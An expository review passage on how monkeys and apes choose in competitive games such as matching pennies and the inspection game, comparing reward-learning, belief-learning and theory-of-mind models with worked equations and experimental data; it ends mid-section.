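# How non-human primates predict an opponent's choices in competitive games

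## Competitive games, learning models and theory of mind

To study how monkeys and apes anticipate others' choices, researchers in comparative cognition and neuroscience have them play simple competitive games for food or juice. The animal and an opponent each pick one of two options at the same time, and their two choices determine who gets the reward. The opponent may be a computer program, a human caregiver or another animal. Macaques usually choose by moving their eyes to a target on a screen, and chimpanzees by pressing a touch panel. Wang and Kwan (2023), in *Competitive and cooperative games for probing the neural basis of social decision-making*, write that games are useful because free social behaviour is very hard to quantify, whereas a game has a calculable best strategy that researchers can compare with an animal's choices.

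An animal that does well in a competitive game might be repeating whatever choice was rewarded last time, tracking how often the opponent makes each choice, or reasoning about what the opponent expects. Researchers disagree about which of these methods animals use. The methods often lead to the same choice on any single round, so researchers express each as a mathematical model and test which best predicts the animal's choices over many rounds.

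### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice. The matcher wins if the choices agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Harré (2018), in *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games*, analysed the play of three rhesus monkeys against a computer and scored a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The table below shows the resulting rewards, with the matcher's first in each cell.

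| | Mismatcher goes left | Mismatcher goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher goes left | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Matcher goes right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Write p for the probability that the matcher goes left and q for the probability that the mismatcher does. The matcher wins if both go left or both go right, so

matcher's expected reward = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose q is 0.6. Going left then wins 60% of the time and going right 40%, so the matcher should always go left. But then the mismatcher should always go right, so the matcher should switch to right too, and so on. This cycle stops only when both players go left half the time. When q is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 whatever p is, so the matcher can't gain by changing, and the same holds for the mismatcher when p is 0.5. Neither player can gain by departing alone from this pair of random choice rules, which game theorists call a mixed-strategy equilibrium.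 Such equilibria are easy to find because every option a player uses in equilibrium must have the same expected payoff (Krueger, Grafman and McCabe, 2008, *Neural correlates of economic game playing*).

This property has an odd consequence when the rewards are unequal. Suppose a match on the left gives the matcher 3 and a match on the right gives 1. For the matcher's two options to be worth the same, 3q must equal 1 − q, so the mismatcher must choose left with probability q = one quarter. The mismatcher therefore has to shift towards the right, even though its own rewards have not changed, while the matcher stays at half and half. Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) had chimpanzees play one another at games with payoffs altered in this way. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, they describe the predictions as extremely counterintuitive.

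A monkey can choose each option at the right frequency and still lose if its sequence of choices is predictable. For example, a monkey that strictly alternates left and right goes left half the time but loses every round to an opponent that has spotted the pattern. If the opponent guesses the monkey's next choice correctly with probability g, the monkey wins with probability 1 − g, so any regularity that raises g above one half reduces its reward. Some of the computer programs that monkeys have played against search the record of earlier rounds for such regularities.

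Win-stay/lose-switch is the rule of repeating the last choice if it was rewarded and changing otherwise. Under this rule, a matcher who chooses left wins and stays left if the opponent also chose left, but loses and switches to the right if the opponent chose right. Either way, the matcher's next choice copies the opponent's last one. Harré points out that behaviour in this game therefore can't distinguish win-stay/lose-switch from a rule of copying the opponent, even though the first rule uses only the player's own rewards and the second uses only the opponent's choices.

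Near-equilibrium play does not show how the animal reached it. A person can work out the equilibrium of a simple game from its payoff table, but according to Wang and Kwan, players usually reach it through long practice. Finding out how an animal chooses requires examining how each choice depends on earlier rounds.

### Learning from rewards, and learning from the opponent

The simplest learning models leave the opponent out altogether. In reward learning (most papers say "reinforcement learning"), the animal carries a running estimate of how much reward each option brings. Modellers call this estimate the option's value and write it Q. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, set out the standard version, in which the value of the chosen option moves part of the way towards the reward r that followed:

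new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the reward the animal got minus the reward it expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the old value. At α = 0 the animal never learns, and at α = 1 the new value equals the latest reward, regardless of earlier ones.

A second rule turns values into choices. The usual one is softmax, under which the animal favours the option with the higher value without always taking it. For two options it reduces to

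P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q for left − Q for right)))

Here β, the "inverse temperature", sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the animal chooses either option with equal probability, and at very high β it nearly always chooses the one with the higher value.

A monkey with α = 0.2 and β = 5 whose values for left and right both start at 0.5 is equally likely to go either way. If it goes left and wins, the prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value of left rises by 0.2 × 0.5 to 0.6. The value of right stays at 0.5 because the monkey did not try it. The difference is now 0.1, so softmax raises the chance of going left from 50% to 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.1)), or about 62%. An opponent that knew these numbers could win the next round 62% of the time. If the monkey goes left again and loses, the error is −0.6, the value of left drops to 0.48, and the chance of a third left falls to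 47.5%.

A player can use the same arithmetic to track the opponent instead. In belief learning, the player estimates from past choices how likely the opponent is to make each choice, then picks the best reply. Suppose the monkey thinks the opponent is as likely to go left as right, and the opponent goes left. With the same learning rate, the monkey's estimate of the chance that the opponent will go left again rises from 0.5 to 0.6. By the payoff table, left is now worth 0.6 to the monkey and right only 0.4. The belief learner has lowered the value of right without ever trying it, which the reward learner did not do, and experimenters can look for this difference.

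According to *Patients with basal ganglia damage show preserved learning in an economic game* (2019), a study of human players, belief learning has two computationally equivalent interpretations, and only one of them involves beliefs about the opponent. In the example above, a player that knew the payoff table could make the same choices without representing the opponent, by raising one value and lowering the other after each round.

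### Theory of mind

Psychologists have a more demanding standard for whether an animal understands others. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper on chimpanzees, and wrote that an individual has one if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly, and because attributing them allows predictions about behaviour. *Understanding the Brain as a Mentalizing Machine with a Symbol Grounding Function* (Kaneko, Ninomiya and Isoda, 2026) describes the idea in computational terms, as inferring the hidden states behind others' actions from partial sensory information.

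Premack and Woodruff's evidence came from Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second films of a man struggling to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem, which involved a box weighed down with cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah understood that the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. But they also suggested that she might have climbed and reached for things often enough herself to recognise an unfinished sequence and complete it, and they conceded that this experiment could not decide between the two interpretations. In studies of competitive games, reward learning is a similar explanation based on past experience, and any account based on mind-reading has to explain the animals' choices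 better than reward learning does.

In competitive games, it helps to distinguish between inferring what an opponent wants, what it knows and what it will do. An animal could be sensitive to wants or knowledge but not to the other, and it could predict an opponent's behaviour without attributing either state.

- Predicting an action means expecting a particular next move. In *Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners* (2019), monkeys watching a partner choose between objects looked longer at the one the partner was about to pick.
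- Inferring a belief means working out what another individual takes to be true, even if it is false. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), showed apes a film in which a man saw a character hide in a haystack and did not see it leave; most of the apes that looked at either of two haystacks looked first at the one where he wrongly thought it was.
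- Inferring a value means estimating how much a reward is worth to another animal in its present situation. Taniuchi, Hieida and colleagues (2025), in *Social Comparison without Explicit Inference of Others’ Reward Values*, ask whether a macaque that sees a partner waiting for water works out how much the partner prizes the water, or only registers how often the partner gets it.

Taniuchi and colleagues distinguish the subjective value of a reward from its physical amount. In the experiment whose data they use, a monkey's own chance of water stayed at 20% while its partner's rose from 25% to 75%. The monkey licked less in anticipation as its partner's chance increased, which suggests that the same water had become worth less to it. To infer subjective value, a monkey would have to recognize this kind of change in another monkey.

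The evidence that primates attribute false beliefs is contested. Of the 30 apes that looked at either place in the haystack film, 20 looked first at the "false belief" one, a margin that chance could have produced. A second film, with boxes, gave a clearer result, 17 of 22. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge that an ape could do this by using a rule about behaviour (people search for things where they last saw them), but think such a rule fits poorly with the wider evidence on apes. For macaques, the species in most of the computer games, published claims conflict. Taniuchi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hayashi and colleagues as evidence that monkeys attribute beliefs, whereas Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, write that there is currently no evidence that macaques attribute false beliefs.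 They do accept that macaques can tell a knowledgeable person from an ignorant one and interpret actions in terms of goals.

Townrow and Krupenye reported that bonobos point to hidden food more often when the person with them does not know where it is. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objects that the bonobos' history of rewards could explain the difference, because they had already learned during familiarisation that a person who saw the food being hidden would hand it over without any pointing. The objection relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's requirement that a test of theory of mind be new to the animal. Repeated games fall far short of this requirement. Each of Harré's three monkeys played at least 28,344 rounds against each of two programs, and one played 70,111 against a single program. Novelty therefore cannot rule out habit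 in these games, and the argument has to rest on which model predicts the choices best.

### Fitting and comparing models

Researchers fit a learning model to a session of play by finding the parameter values that make the animal's recorded choices most probable. For each round, the model gives the probability of the choice the animal actually made, using only what had happened in earlier rounds. Suppose the monkey in the earlier example went left and won, went left and lost, then went right. With α = 0.2 and β = 5, those three choices had probabilities of 0.5, 0.622 and 0.525, which multiply to a likelihood of about 0.16. Multiplying thousands of probabilities gives a number too small for a computer to handle, so modellers add their logarithms instead, which here gives −0.693 − 0.474 − 0.644 = −1.811. A search program tries other values of α and β and keeps the pair with the highest total.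 Choosing at random would score −2.079 on the same three choices, so the learning model does a little better, but three choices are too few to support a conclusion.

Comparing two models by these totals alone would be unfair, because a model with more parameters can nearly always get closer to the data. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a "model" with one parameter for every choice, which fits perfectly and explains nothing. One remedy is to fit each model to part of the data and score it on the rest. Another is to charge for complexity, as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does:

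BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + k ln T

Here k is the number of free parameters and T is the number of choices, and a lower score is better. With 1,000 choices, each parameter adds 6.9 points. If a two-parameter model reaches a log-likelihood of −680 and a three-parameter model reaches −678, their scores are 1,373.8 and 1,376.7, so the simpler model scores better even though the other fits more closely.

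The model that wins such a comparison has only beaten the other models included, and the true process may not be among them. The models may also be too similar to tell apart using the data. Wilson and Collins recommend checking this by simulating choices from each model and testing whether the comparison identifies the model that produced them. In their example, a gambling task with 1,000 choices, it identified the most complex of five models only 30% of the time when choices were noisy. The problem is worse in matching pennies, because the better an animal plays against a strong opponent, the more its choices resemble coin tosses and the less pattern there is for any model to detect.

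### The competing accounts

The accounts differ on what the animal learns from a round. Suppose a monkey in the matcher's role and its opponent both choose left, so the monkey wins.

| Account | What the monkey would take from the round |
|---|---|
| Reward learning | Left paid, so left is worth more. Win-stay/lose-switch is the version with a memory of one round. |
| Belief learning | The opponent went left, so it is more likely to go left again. |
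| Influence learning | As in belief learning, with a correction: the opponent has just seen the monkey go left and may now lean right to avoid a match. |
| k-ToM | The opponent has expectations of its own, and the monkey can work out what they are and what the opponent will do about them. |

k-ToM is a family of Bayesian models in which k is the number of levels of "I believe that you believe" in a player's reasoning. A 0-ToM player only tracks the opponent's choices. A 1-ToM player assumes that the opponent is a 0-ToM player tracking the 1-ToM player's choices, and each further level adds another such step.

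The four accounts in the table all concern what the opponent will do next. The table therefore omits value inference, the idea that a primate estimates what a reward is worth to another animal.

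## The view that monkeys learn only from their own rewards

On the simplest account, a monkey in a competitive game becomes more likely to repeat choices that brought juice and less likely to repeat choices that brought nothing, just as it would with two unpredictable food dispensers. It does not represent its opponent at all. If this rule can reproduce what monkeys do, including how their play changes when the opponent changes, then explaining their play does not require assuming that they model the opponent.

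The main evidence comes from rhesus monkeys that played matching pennies against a computer. In *Reinforcement learning and decision making in monkeys during a competitive game*, Lee, Conroy and colleagues (2004) concluded that the monkeys used reinforcement learning to look for the best strategy. In *Prefrontal cortex and decision making in a mixed-strategy game*, Lee, Barraclough and Conroy (2004) suggested that how players adapt to one another might resemble reinforcement learning.

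### The task and the three computer opponents

Three monkeys, known as C, E and F, played the matcher. *Neural mechanism for stochastic behaviour during a competitive game* (Soltani, Lee and Wang, 2006) describes each round. The monkey fixed its eyes on a small yellow square in the centre of a screen. After half a second, two identical green disks appeared, one on each side. Half a second later the square vanished, and the monkey had one second to look at one of the disks, then had to hold its gaze there for another half second. A red circle appeared briefly around the disk the computer had picked, and if the monkey had picked the same one, it got a drop of fruit juice.

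The experimenters used three computer programs, one after another. Algorithm 0 picked left or right with equal probability, so the monkey won half the time whatever it chose.

Algorithm 1 tried to predict the monkey's next choice from its earlier choices that day. Before each round it went through these steps:

1. It calculated how often the monkey had gone right overall, and how often it had gone right after the same last choice, the same last two choices, and so on up to four.
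2. It tested whether each of these five frequencies differed significantly from one half.
3. If none did, it chose at random, like algorithm 0.
4. If any did, it took the one furthest from one half. Where that frequency gave the monkey a probability p of picking a disk, the computer picked the same disk with probability 1 − p.

Suppose the monkey has just gone left twice, and in the past it went right 70% of the time after two lefts. The computer now goes right only 30% of the time. If the monkey still goes right 70% of the time, it wins with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, instead of 50%.

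Algorithm 2 ran the same tests plus four more, which used both the monkey's choices and its rewards from the last one to four rounds. It could detect, for example, that the monkey usually chose right again after winning on the right.

Algorithm 1 cannot detect win-stay/lose-switch. A matcher using that rule copies the opponent's last choice, so if the computer has been choosing at random, the monkey's choices look random too, and algorithm 1 finds no pattern in them. Algorithm 2 would find the pattern quickly because it also checks what the monkey does after wins and losses.

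### What the monkeys did

The table gives the averages that Soltani and colleagues report for each monkey.

| Opponent | Monkey | Went right | Won juice | Followed win-stay/lose-switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 0 | C | 70.0% | 49.7% | 66.7% |
| | E | 90.2% | 49.9% | 50.8% |
| | F | 33.2% | 48.9% | 57.2% |
| Algorithm 1 | C | 48.9% | 48.9% | 64.6% |
| | E | 51.1% | 49.1% | 73.1% |
| | F | 49.0% | 49.5% | 63.3% |
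| Algorithm 2 | C | 48.6% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| | E | 49.1% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| | F | 47.2% | 47.8% | 56.5% |

Against algorithm 0, all three monkeys favoured one side, and monkey E favoured it so strongly that it repeated its previous choice on 98% of rounds. Its win-stay/lose-switch figure was low because an animal that always repeats its choice follows the rule after every win but breaks it after every loss.

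Side preferences almost disappeared when algorithm 1 began to penalise them, and all three monkeys came within about one percentage point of choosing each side equally often. They kept using win-stay/lose-switch, which algorithm 1 did not penalise. When algorithm 2 did penalise it, they followed the rule between 53% and 57% of the time. If monkey E had continued to follow it 73% of the time against an opponent that had detected this pattern and exploited no other, it would have won only 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 of its rounds, or about 39%. It won 47%. A perfectly random player would have won 50%, so the monkeys' remaining habits still lost them two or three rewards in every hundred rounds.

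The monkeys' play also changed slowly, over many days. Soltani and colleagues found that all three used win-stay/lose-switch more and more during the algorithm 1 stage, monkey E most of all. They used it less after algorithm 2 began. The monkeys received no signal that the program had changed, but they won less often for a while.

Overall, the monkeys kept the habits that didn't reduce their juice rewards and gave up most of those that did. An animal could do this without knowing anything about its opponent, because it only needs to know how much juice its choices bring.

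Studies of rodents strengthen this argument. Wang and Kwan compared macaques with mice that had played against the same program, and found that similar reward-learning models described both species. The macaques' choices depended on several past rounds, whereas the mice's depended more on the latest one. *The Memory Trace Supporting Lose-Shift Responding Decays Rapidly after Reward Omission* found that rats won about as often as monkeys had against the same algorithm. Playing this well evidently does not require a primate's understanding of others, although macaques could still do it by a different method from rodents.

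### The reward-learning model and the side bias

Lee and colleagues fitted the monkeys' choices with a reward-learning model slightly different from the one in the previous section. Each disk has a value V, and after every round both values shrink to a fraction α of what they were. The value of the chosen disk then changes by a further amount, which depends on whether the monkey won:

chosen disk, rewarded: new V = αV + Δ1

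chosen disk, not rewarded: new V = αV + Δ2

other disk: new V = αV

In this model α is the fraction of the old value that remains, so a high α means a long memory. (In the previous section, α was the learning rate.) The probability of going right again depends on the difference between the two values:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V for right − V for left)))

The formula needs no separate β, because the sizes of Δ1 and Δ2 already determine how strongly past rewards affect choices.

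Soltani and colleagues used this model to explain why monkeys develop a side preference against a random opponent. Let U be the value of right minus the value of left. Against algorithm 0, every choice wins half the time. Going right therefore raises U by (Δ1 + Δ2)/2 on average, and going left lowers it by the same amount. Weighting these two changes by how often the monkey makes each choice gives

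average new U = αU + (P(right) − 0.5)(Δ1 + Δ2)

If U is zero, the monkey chooses each side equally often, and on average U stays at zero. But a run of luck will sooner or later push U slightly to one side, and the model's behaviour then depends on whether this lead shrinks or grows. For small values of U, P(right) is close to 0.5 + U/4. Putting that into the equation gives

average new U ≈ (α + (Δ1 + Δ2)/4) × U

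The lead shrinks if the number in brackets is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. If Δ1 + Δ2 is positive, that number is above 1 exactly when (1 − α)/(Δ1 + Δ2) is less than 0.25.

For monkey E, the fit to the last two days of algorithm 0 gave α = 0.6843, Δ1 = 2.0227 and Δ2 = 1.1515. The ratio is 0.3157/3.1742, or about 0.10, well below the threshold. The number in brackets is about 1.48, so a small lead grows by nearly half each round. If U reaches 0.1, the monkey chooses right 52.5% of the time, and the average value of U one round later is 0.15. U continues to rise on average until the decay cancels out the gains, at which point the monkey would choose its preferred side 99% of the time. Monkey E did end up choosing only the right-hand disk.

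Monkeys C and F had ratios of 0.234 and 0.228, just below the threshold. The same calculation gives preferences of about 72% for C and 75% for F. Over the whole algorithm 0 stage, C chose its favoured side on 70% of rounds and F on 67%. The model does not predict which side a monkey will prefer, because a lead can start on either side.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. The parameters came from the same choices they explain, so some agreement was to be expected. The result for monkey C also depends on a Δ2 of just 0.003, which did not differ significantly from zero. Setting it to zero would raise the ratio to 0.256, where equal choice is stable. In monkey E, Δ2 was large and positive, so a choice became more attractive even when it went unrewarded. That looks more like a habit of repeating choices than learning from reward. Soltani and colleagues also acknowledge that the algorithm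 0 data cannot distinguish a preference produced by learning from one the animal already had. A monkey also had no reason to avoid a preference, because having one did not reduce the juice it earned.

Lee and Wang (2009), in *Mechanisms for Stochastic Decision Making in the Primate Frontal Cortex*, compared the reward-learning model with a simpler one in which the monkey follows win-stay/lose-switch with a fixed probability. They used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises the reward-learning model for having three parameters instead of one. Reward learning scored better in 70 of 125 sessions against algorithm 1, close to an even split, and in 62 of 97 sessions against algorithm 2. Lee and Wang infer that win-stay/lose-switch largely determined the monkeys' choices against algorithm 1 and that the monkeys relied on it less once it stopped working. Both models use only the monkey's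 own choices and rewards, so comparing them could not have shown whether monkeys track their opponent.

Macaques also learn gradually from reward in tasks with no opponent. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which three macaques and 32 people chose between an option that always paid and one that never did. The two options were swapped occasionally, without warning, so a single unrewarded choice showed that a swap had happened. People switched after 96% of unrewarded choices, but macaques switched after only 71%. A win-stay/lose-switch model described the people best, while a model that updates values gradually described the macaques best. Reward learning is therefore a plausible default for a macaque in a competitive game, though this task cannot show whether the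 animal does something more when it has an opponent.

### How a network without an opponent model plays almost randomly

Monkeys that play matching pennies well make choices that look nearly random. To model this behavior, Soltani and colleagues built a simulated brain circuit with no way of generating randomness on purpose and no understanding that the opponent is looking for patterns.

The circuit contains 2,000 simulated neurons. One group of 240 favours the left disk and another of 240 favours the right. Each group excites itself and suppresses the other through a shared pool of inhibitory neurons. When the disks appear, both groups receive input and compete. The circuit chooses when one group's firing rate is clearly higher than the other's. Because the firing is noisy, the same inputs can lead to different choices on different rounds.

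The strength of each group's input depends on its synapses, the connections that bring signals into it. Every adjustable synapse is either strong or weak. If c is the fraction of strong ones, the circuit's choices follow a softmax curve:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c for right − c for left)/σ))

Here σ measures how noisy the choice is. In the simulated circuit it was 0.21, so if 52% of the synapses for right and 48% of those for left are strong, the circuit goes right about 55% of the time.

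After each round, some synapses change state. If the circuit chooses right and wins, each weak synapse onto the "right" group has a probability q of becoming strong, and each strong synapse onto the "left" group has the same probability of becoming weak. If it chooses right and loses, strong synapses onto the "right" group can become weak, and weak synapses onto the "left" group can become strong. The value of q can differ between wins and losses.

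For example, suppose 50% of the synapses on each side are strong and q is 0.1 for both outcomes. A win on the right changes the fractions to 55% on the right and 45% on the left, which raises the chance of choosing right again to about 62%. If the next choice is also right but loses, the fractions become 49.5% and 50.5%, and the chance of choosing right drops to about 49%.

If the opponent detects that the circuit favors right, it chooses left more often. The circuit's choices of right then lose more often, and those losses weaken the synapses that drive them. The fractions of strong synapses for the two options end up nearly equal, so noise in the firing determines each choice. Soltani and colleagues tested this by giving one group of neurons a constant extra input, equivalent to a 40-point difference in the fraction of strong synapses. Against algorithm 1, the synapses compensated for most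 of the difference within about ten rounds.

The same circuit can develop a strong side preference against algorithm 0, because that algorithm does nothing to correct it. Lee and Wang conclude that a decision circuit can play randomly even if randomness is not a goal and the circuit has no dedicated random-number generator. The circuit responds to rewards, and a competitive opponent takes away the rewards for any predictable pattern. This is probably the best argument that near-equilibrium play is not evidence of strategic reasoning.

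However, the circuit needs a particular learning rule to match the monkeys. When Soltani and colleagues changed only the synapses for the chosen disk, as in the standard reward-learning model from the previous section, the circuit repeated its choices too often. The chosen disk usually has the stronger synapses already, so they may still be stronger after a loss weakens them. The circuit then repeats its choice after a loss, when win-stay/lose-switch requires it to change. Against algorithm 1, the monkeys stayed after wins about as often as they switched after losses, and they repeated their previous choice on only 50% to 52% of rounds.

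Lee and Wang add that, with this rule, the circuit's rate of win-stay/lose-switch could not exceed about 65%, while monkeys could reach nearly 100%. The algorithm 1 averages in the table are well below 100%, and only monkey E's is above 65%, so the monkeys' balance between staying and switching is better evidence against the rule than the 65% limit is.

### Slow changes in how the monkeys learned

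With fixed settings, the circuit still could not explain why the monkeys' play changed over days. When Soltani and colleagues fitted it to each day's data separately, the learning probabilities rose during the algorithm 1 stage and fell during the algorithm 2 stage. They therefore added a second, slower process, which they call meta-learning, that adjusts the learning settings.

The process works by trial and error. Every 200 rounds, it makes small random changes to the two learning probabilities and to σ. It then compares the recent reward rate with a longer-run average and updates each setting:

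new setting = old setting + ν × (recent reward rate − long-run reward rate) × random change

The constant ν controls the size of the adjustment. The setting moves further in the same direction if rewards have gone up since the change, and moves back if they have gone down.

Soltani and colleagues simulated 200 days of play, with about 1,000 rounds a day. In one run, the circuit used win-stay/lose-switch more and more against algorithm 1, much as monkey E had. This didn't lower its reward rate, so its settings could drift. When algorithm 2 replaced algorithm 1, the reward rate dipped. The learning probability after losses then fell quickly and σ rose, which made the circuit's choices less predictable and restored its reward rate.

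The simulation only broadly resembles the monkeys' behavior. A second run with the same starting settings took a different course, more like that of monkey C, and a process that can produce such varied histories is hard to refute with three animals. Soltani and colleagues also capped σ at 0.25. Without a cap, the circuit could have solved the game by becoming very noisy, but it would then have lost the traces of win-stay/lose-switch that all three monkeys kept. Still, the simulation shows that an animal could adapt to a new opponent over days by monitoring only its own reward rate.

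### The inspection game

In matching pennies, an animal that picks at random plays the equilibrium, so near-equilibrium play is not very informative. Dorris and Glimcher (2004), in *Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex is Correlated with the Relative Subjective Desirability*, used a game in which the equilibrium changes. The inspection game models an employee who can work or shirk and an employer who can pay to check. Two monkeys played the employee, again choosing with eye movements, and a computer played the employer. The monkey could choose a safe option, which always gave a small amount of water, or a risky option, which gave twice as much if the computer did not inspect and nothing if it did.

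The table gives the payoffs, with the monkey's first. I is the computer's cost of inspecting.

| | Computer inspects | Computer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey takes the certain option | 0.5, 2 − I | 0.5, 2 |
| Monkey takes the risky option | 0, 1 − I | 1, 0 |

The monkey's two options are worth the same when the computer inspects half the time. If the monkey takes the risky option with probability p, the computer's two options are worth the same when

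p(1 − I) + (1 − p)(2 − I) = 2(1 − p)

which simplifies to p = I. At equilibrium, the monkey should therefore take the risky option 10% of the time when inspecting costs 0.1, and 90% of the time when it costs 0.9. The monkey's own payoffs are the same in both cases.

The monkeys never saw the computer's payoffs, so they could not have worked this out in advance, but they could have arrived at the same choices by following their own rewards. Suppose I is 0.1 and the monkey takes the risky option 30% of the time. Inspecting is then worth 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.6 to the computer, and not inspecting is worth 1.4. The computer therefore inspects more than half the time, so the risky option yields less reward than the certain one, and a monkey that learns from its own rewards shifts away from it. When I is 0.9, the same process shifts the monkey towards the risky option.

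The computer estimated how likely the monkey was to take the risky option, using a simple learning rule that moved the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new choice. It corrected for any tendency to repeat or alternate, then usually picked the response with the higher expected payoff.

As the inspection cost rose, the monkeys took the risky option more often, and their choices did not differ significantly from those of eight people who played the same computer. Both species took the risky option more often than at equilibrium when the cost was 0.1 or 0.3, and the monkeys took it less often than at equilibrium when the cost was 0.7 or 0.9. Dorris and Glimcher suggest that the risky option had extra appeal at low costs because only a player who takes it learns whether the computer inspected. That would not explain the opposite error at high costs. They also point out that the computer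 was an imperfect opponent and that the value of water to a monkey may not match its volume.

Dorris and Glimcher recorded from 52 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a region involved in choosing eye movements. The neurons' average firing stayed about the same across the five costs, although the monkeys' choices changed a lot. This fits the idea that the neurons reflect how attractive one option is relative to the other, since the two should be equally attractive at equilibrium.

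Dorris and Glimcher reversed the computer's learning rule, using the computer's choices and the monkey's payoffs to estimate how attractive the risky option was to the monkey in each round. The best-fitting learning rate averaged 0.27. Of the 48 neurons they could analyse this way, 23 fired more during at least one part of the round when the estimate was higher, and six fired less.

Dorris and Glimcher call this a crude estimate, and it does not settle whether the monkey represented an opponent. Although the calculation uses the computer's choices, as belief learning would, a monkey that tracked only how often the risky option yielded water could arrive at a similar estimate. This is because the risky option yields water exactly when the computer does not inspect.

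### What the view leaves unexplained

Matching pennies has the same ambiguity. Suppose that in the reward-learning model Δ2 is the negative of Δ1, so that a loss lowers the chosen disk's value by as much as a win raises it. The update then depends only on what the computer did, as with win-stay/lose-switch, so U rises by Δ1 whenever the computer goes right and falls by Δ1 whenever it goes left. U is therefore a fading record of the opponent's choices, like the one a belief learner would keep, even though the model seems to use only the monkey's rewards.

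The monkeys may have come fairly close to this case. Lee and Wang report that, against algorithm 1, the fitted values tended to rise after rewards and fall after losses. The learning rule that best reproduced the monkeys' play in the simulated circuit also changed the synapses for both disks after every round. Soltani and colleagues call it "belief-dependent" for that reason, although the circuit has no information beyond its own choices and rewards. They doubt that the rule is biologically realistic, because after a loss it strengthens synapses onto inactive neurons.

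Recordings from the monkeys' brains raise a related problem for this view. According to Lee and Wang, some neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps guide decisions, changed their firing depending on the computer's earlier choices. A reward learner might use such signals to estimate which disk was likely to give a reward, so they do not prove that the monkey represented an opponent. But there is no particular reason to expect these signals if the opponent's choices play no separate part in learning.

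Simple reward-learning models also leave out abstract rules, context and knowledge of how the environment changes, all of which Lee and Wang acknowledge may influence animals. The 2004 experiments do little to distinguish reward learning from belief learning, because the two are so similar in the two-choice game. Harré later approached the problem by analysing the same monkeys' records with different statistics. A new version of the game, in which monkeys could win and lose tokens, gave clearer results. The Yale Daily News reported that the monkeys increased their winnings by departing from simple reward learning in ways that countered the computer's strategy.

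## The view that monkeys track the opponent's choices

A monkey could also play by belief learning, tracking its opponent's choices and favouring the best reply. To show that monkeys do this, researchers have to find an effect of the opponent's choices on the monkey's own that the monkey's rewards cannot explain.

### Fictitious play and 0-ToM

The simplest form of belief learning is fictitious play, in which the player counts. If the opponent has gone left L times in n rounds, the player's estimate of the probability that it will go left next is

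p = (L + a) / (n + a + b)

Here a and b are the numbers of imaginary earlier rounds in which the opponent went left and right. They represent the player's belief before the game and stop the player from becoming certain after a single round. *Patients with basal ganglia damage show preserved learning in an economic game* explains that such a player is a Bayesian who believes the opponent draws its choices from a fixed but unknown distribution. The prior belief is a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a set of imaginary counts.

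Suppose a person has hidden a grape in the left hand in 7 of 10 trials. With no imaginary rounds, p is 0.7. If finding the grape is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, an ape that searches left can expect p and an ape that searches right can expect 1 − p. The difference between the two payoffs is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 = 0.4

An ape that follows the softmax rule with β = 5 then searches left with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.4)), or about 88%. With β = 2 the probability is 69%, and an ape that always made the best reply would search left every time. Adding one imaginary round on each side would lower p to 8/12 and the probability for the ape with β = 5 to 84%.

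Fictitious play gives every round the same weight, so new evidence changes the estimate less and less. With no imaginary rounds, the nth choice moves the estimate by 1/n of the prediction error. If the grape is in the right hand on the eleventh trial, p falls from 0.7 to 7/11, or 0.64, but the same prediction error on the thousandth trial would hardly change it. This makes fictitious play poor at tracking an opponent whose habits change. A fixed learning rate gives older rounds less weight, but the player then learns no faster at the start, when it knows almost nothing, than later.

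*Reading wild minds*, a study of seven primate species, describes 0-ToM as an extension of fictitious play. A 0-ToM player tracks how often the opponent makes each choice as that frequency drifts, and the player's uncertainty sets the learning rate. The player assumes only that abrupt changes in the opponent's behaviour are unlikely. It does not interpret the opponent's choices as an attempt to win.

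One can write the update using the log-odds of a left choice, m = ln(p / (1 − p)), and a variance v, which measures how unsure the player is of m. Because the opponent's habits may have drifted since the last round, the player first adds a fixed amount s to the variance. It then sees the opponent's choice, o, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. A standard approximation to Bayes' rule gives

new v = 1 / (1/(v + s) + p(1 − p))

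new m = m + new v × (o − p)

The new variance multiplies the prediction error, so it acts as the learning rate. If the ape puts the chance of left at 0.7 and the grape turns up on the right, the error is −0.7. If v + s is 1, the new variance is 0.83 and the estimate falls to 0.57. If v + s is only 0.1, the new variance is 0.098 and the estimate falls to 0.69.

The value of s determines how this differs from counting. If s is zero and the opponent goes left about half the time, v approaches 4/n after n rounds, so each new choice moves p by about 1/n of the error, as in fictitious play. If s is 0.1, v settles near 0.58, and each new choice moves p by about 15% of the error, however long the game lasts.

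### Why three choices are more informative than two

In matching pennies, reward learning and belief learning nearly always shift an animal's preferences in the same direction. If the opponent chooses left, the preference for left over right grows under both kinds of learning, whether the monkey chose left and won or chose right and lost.

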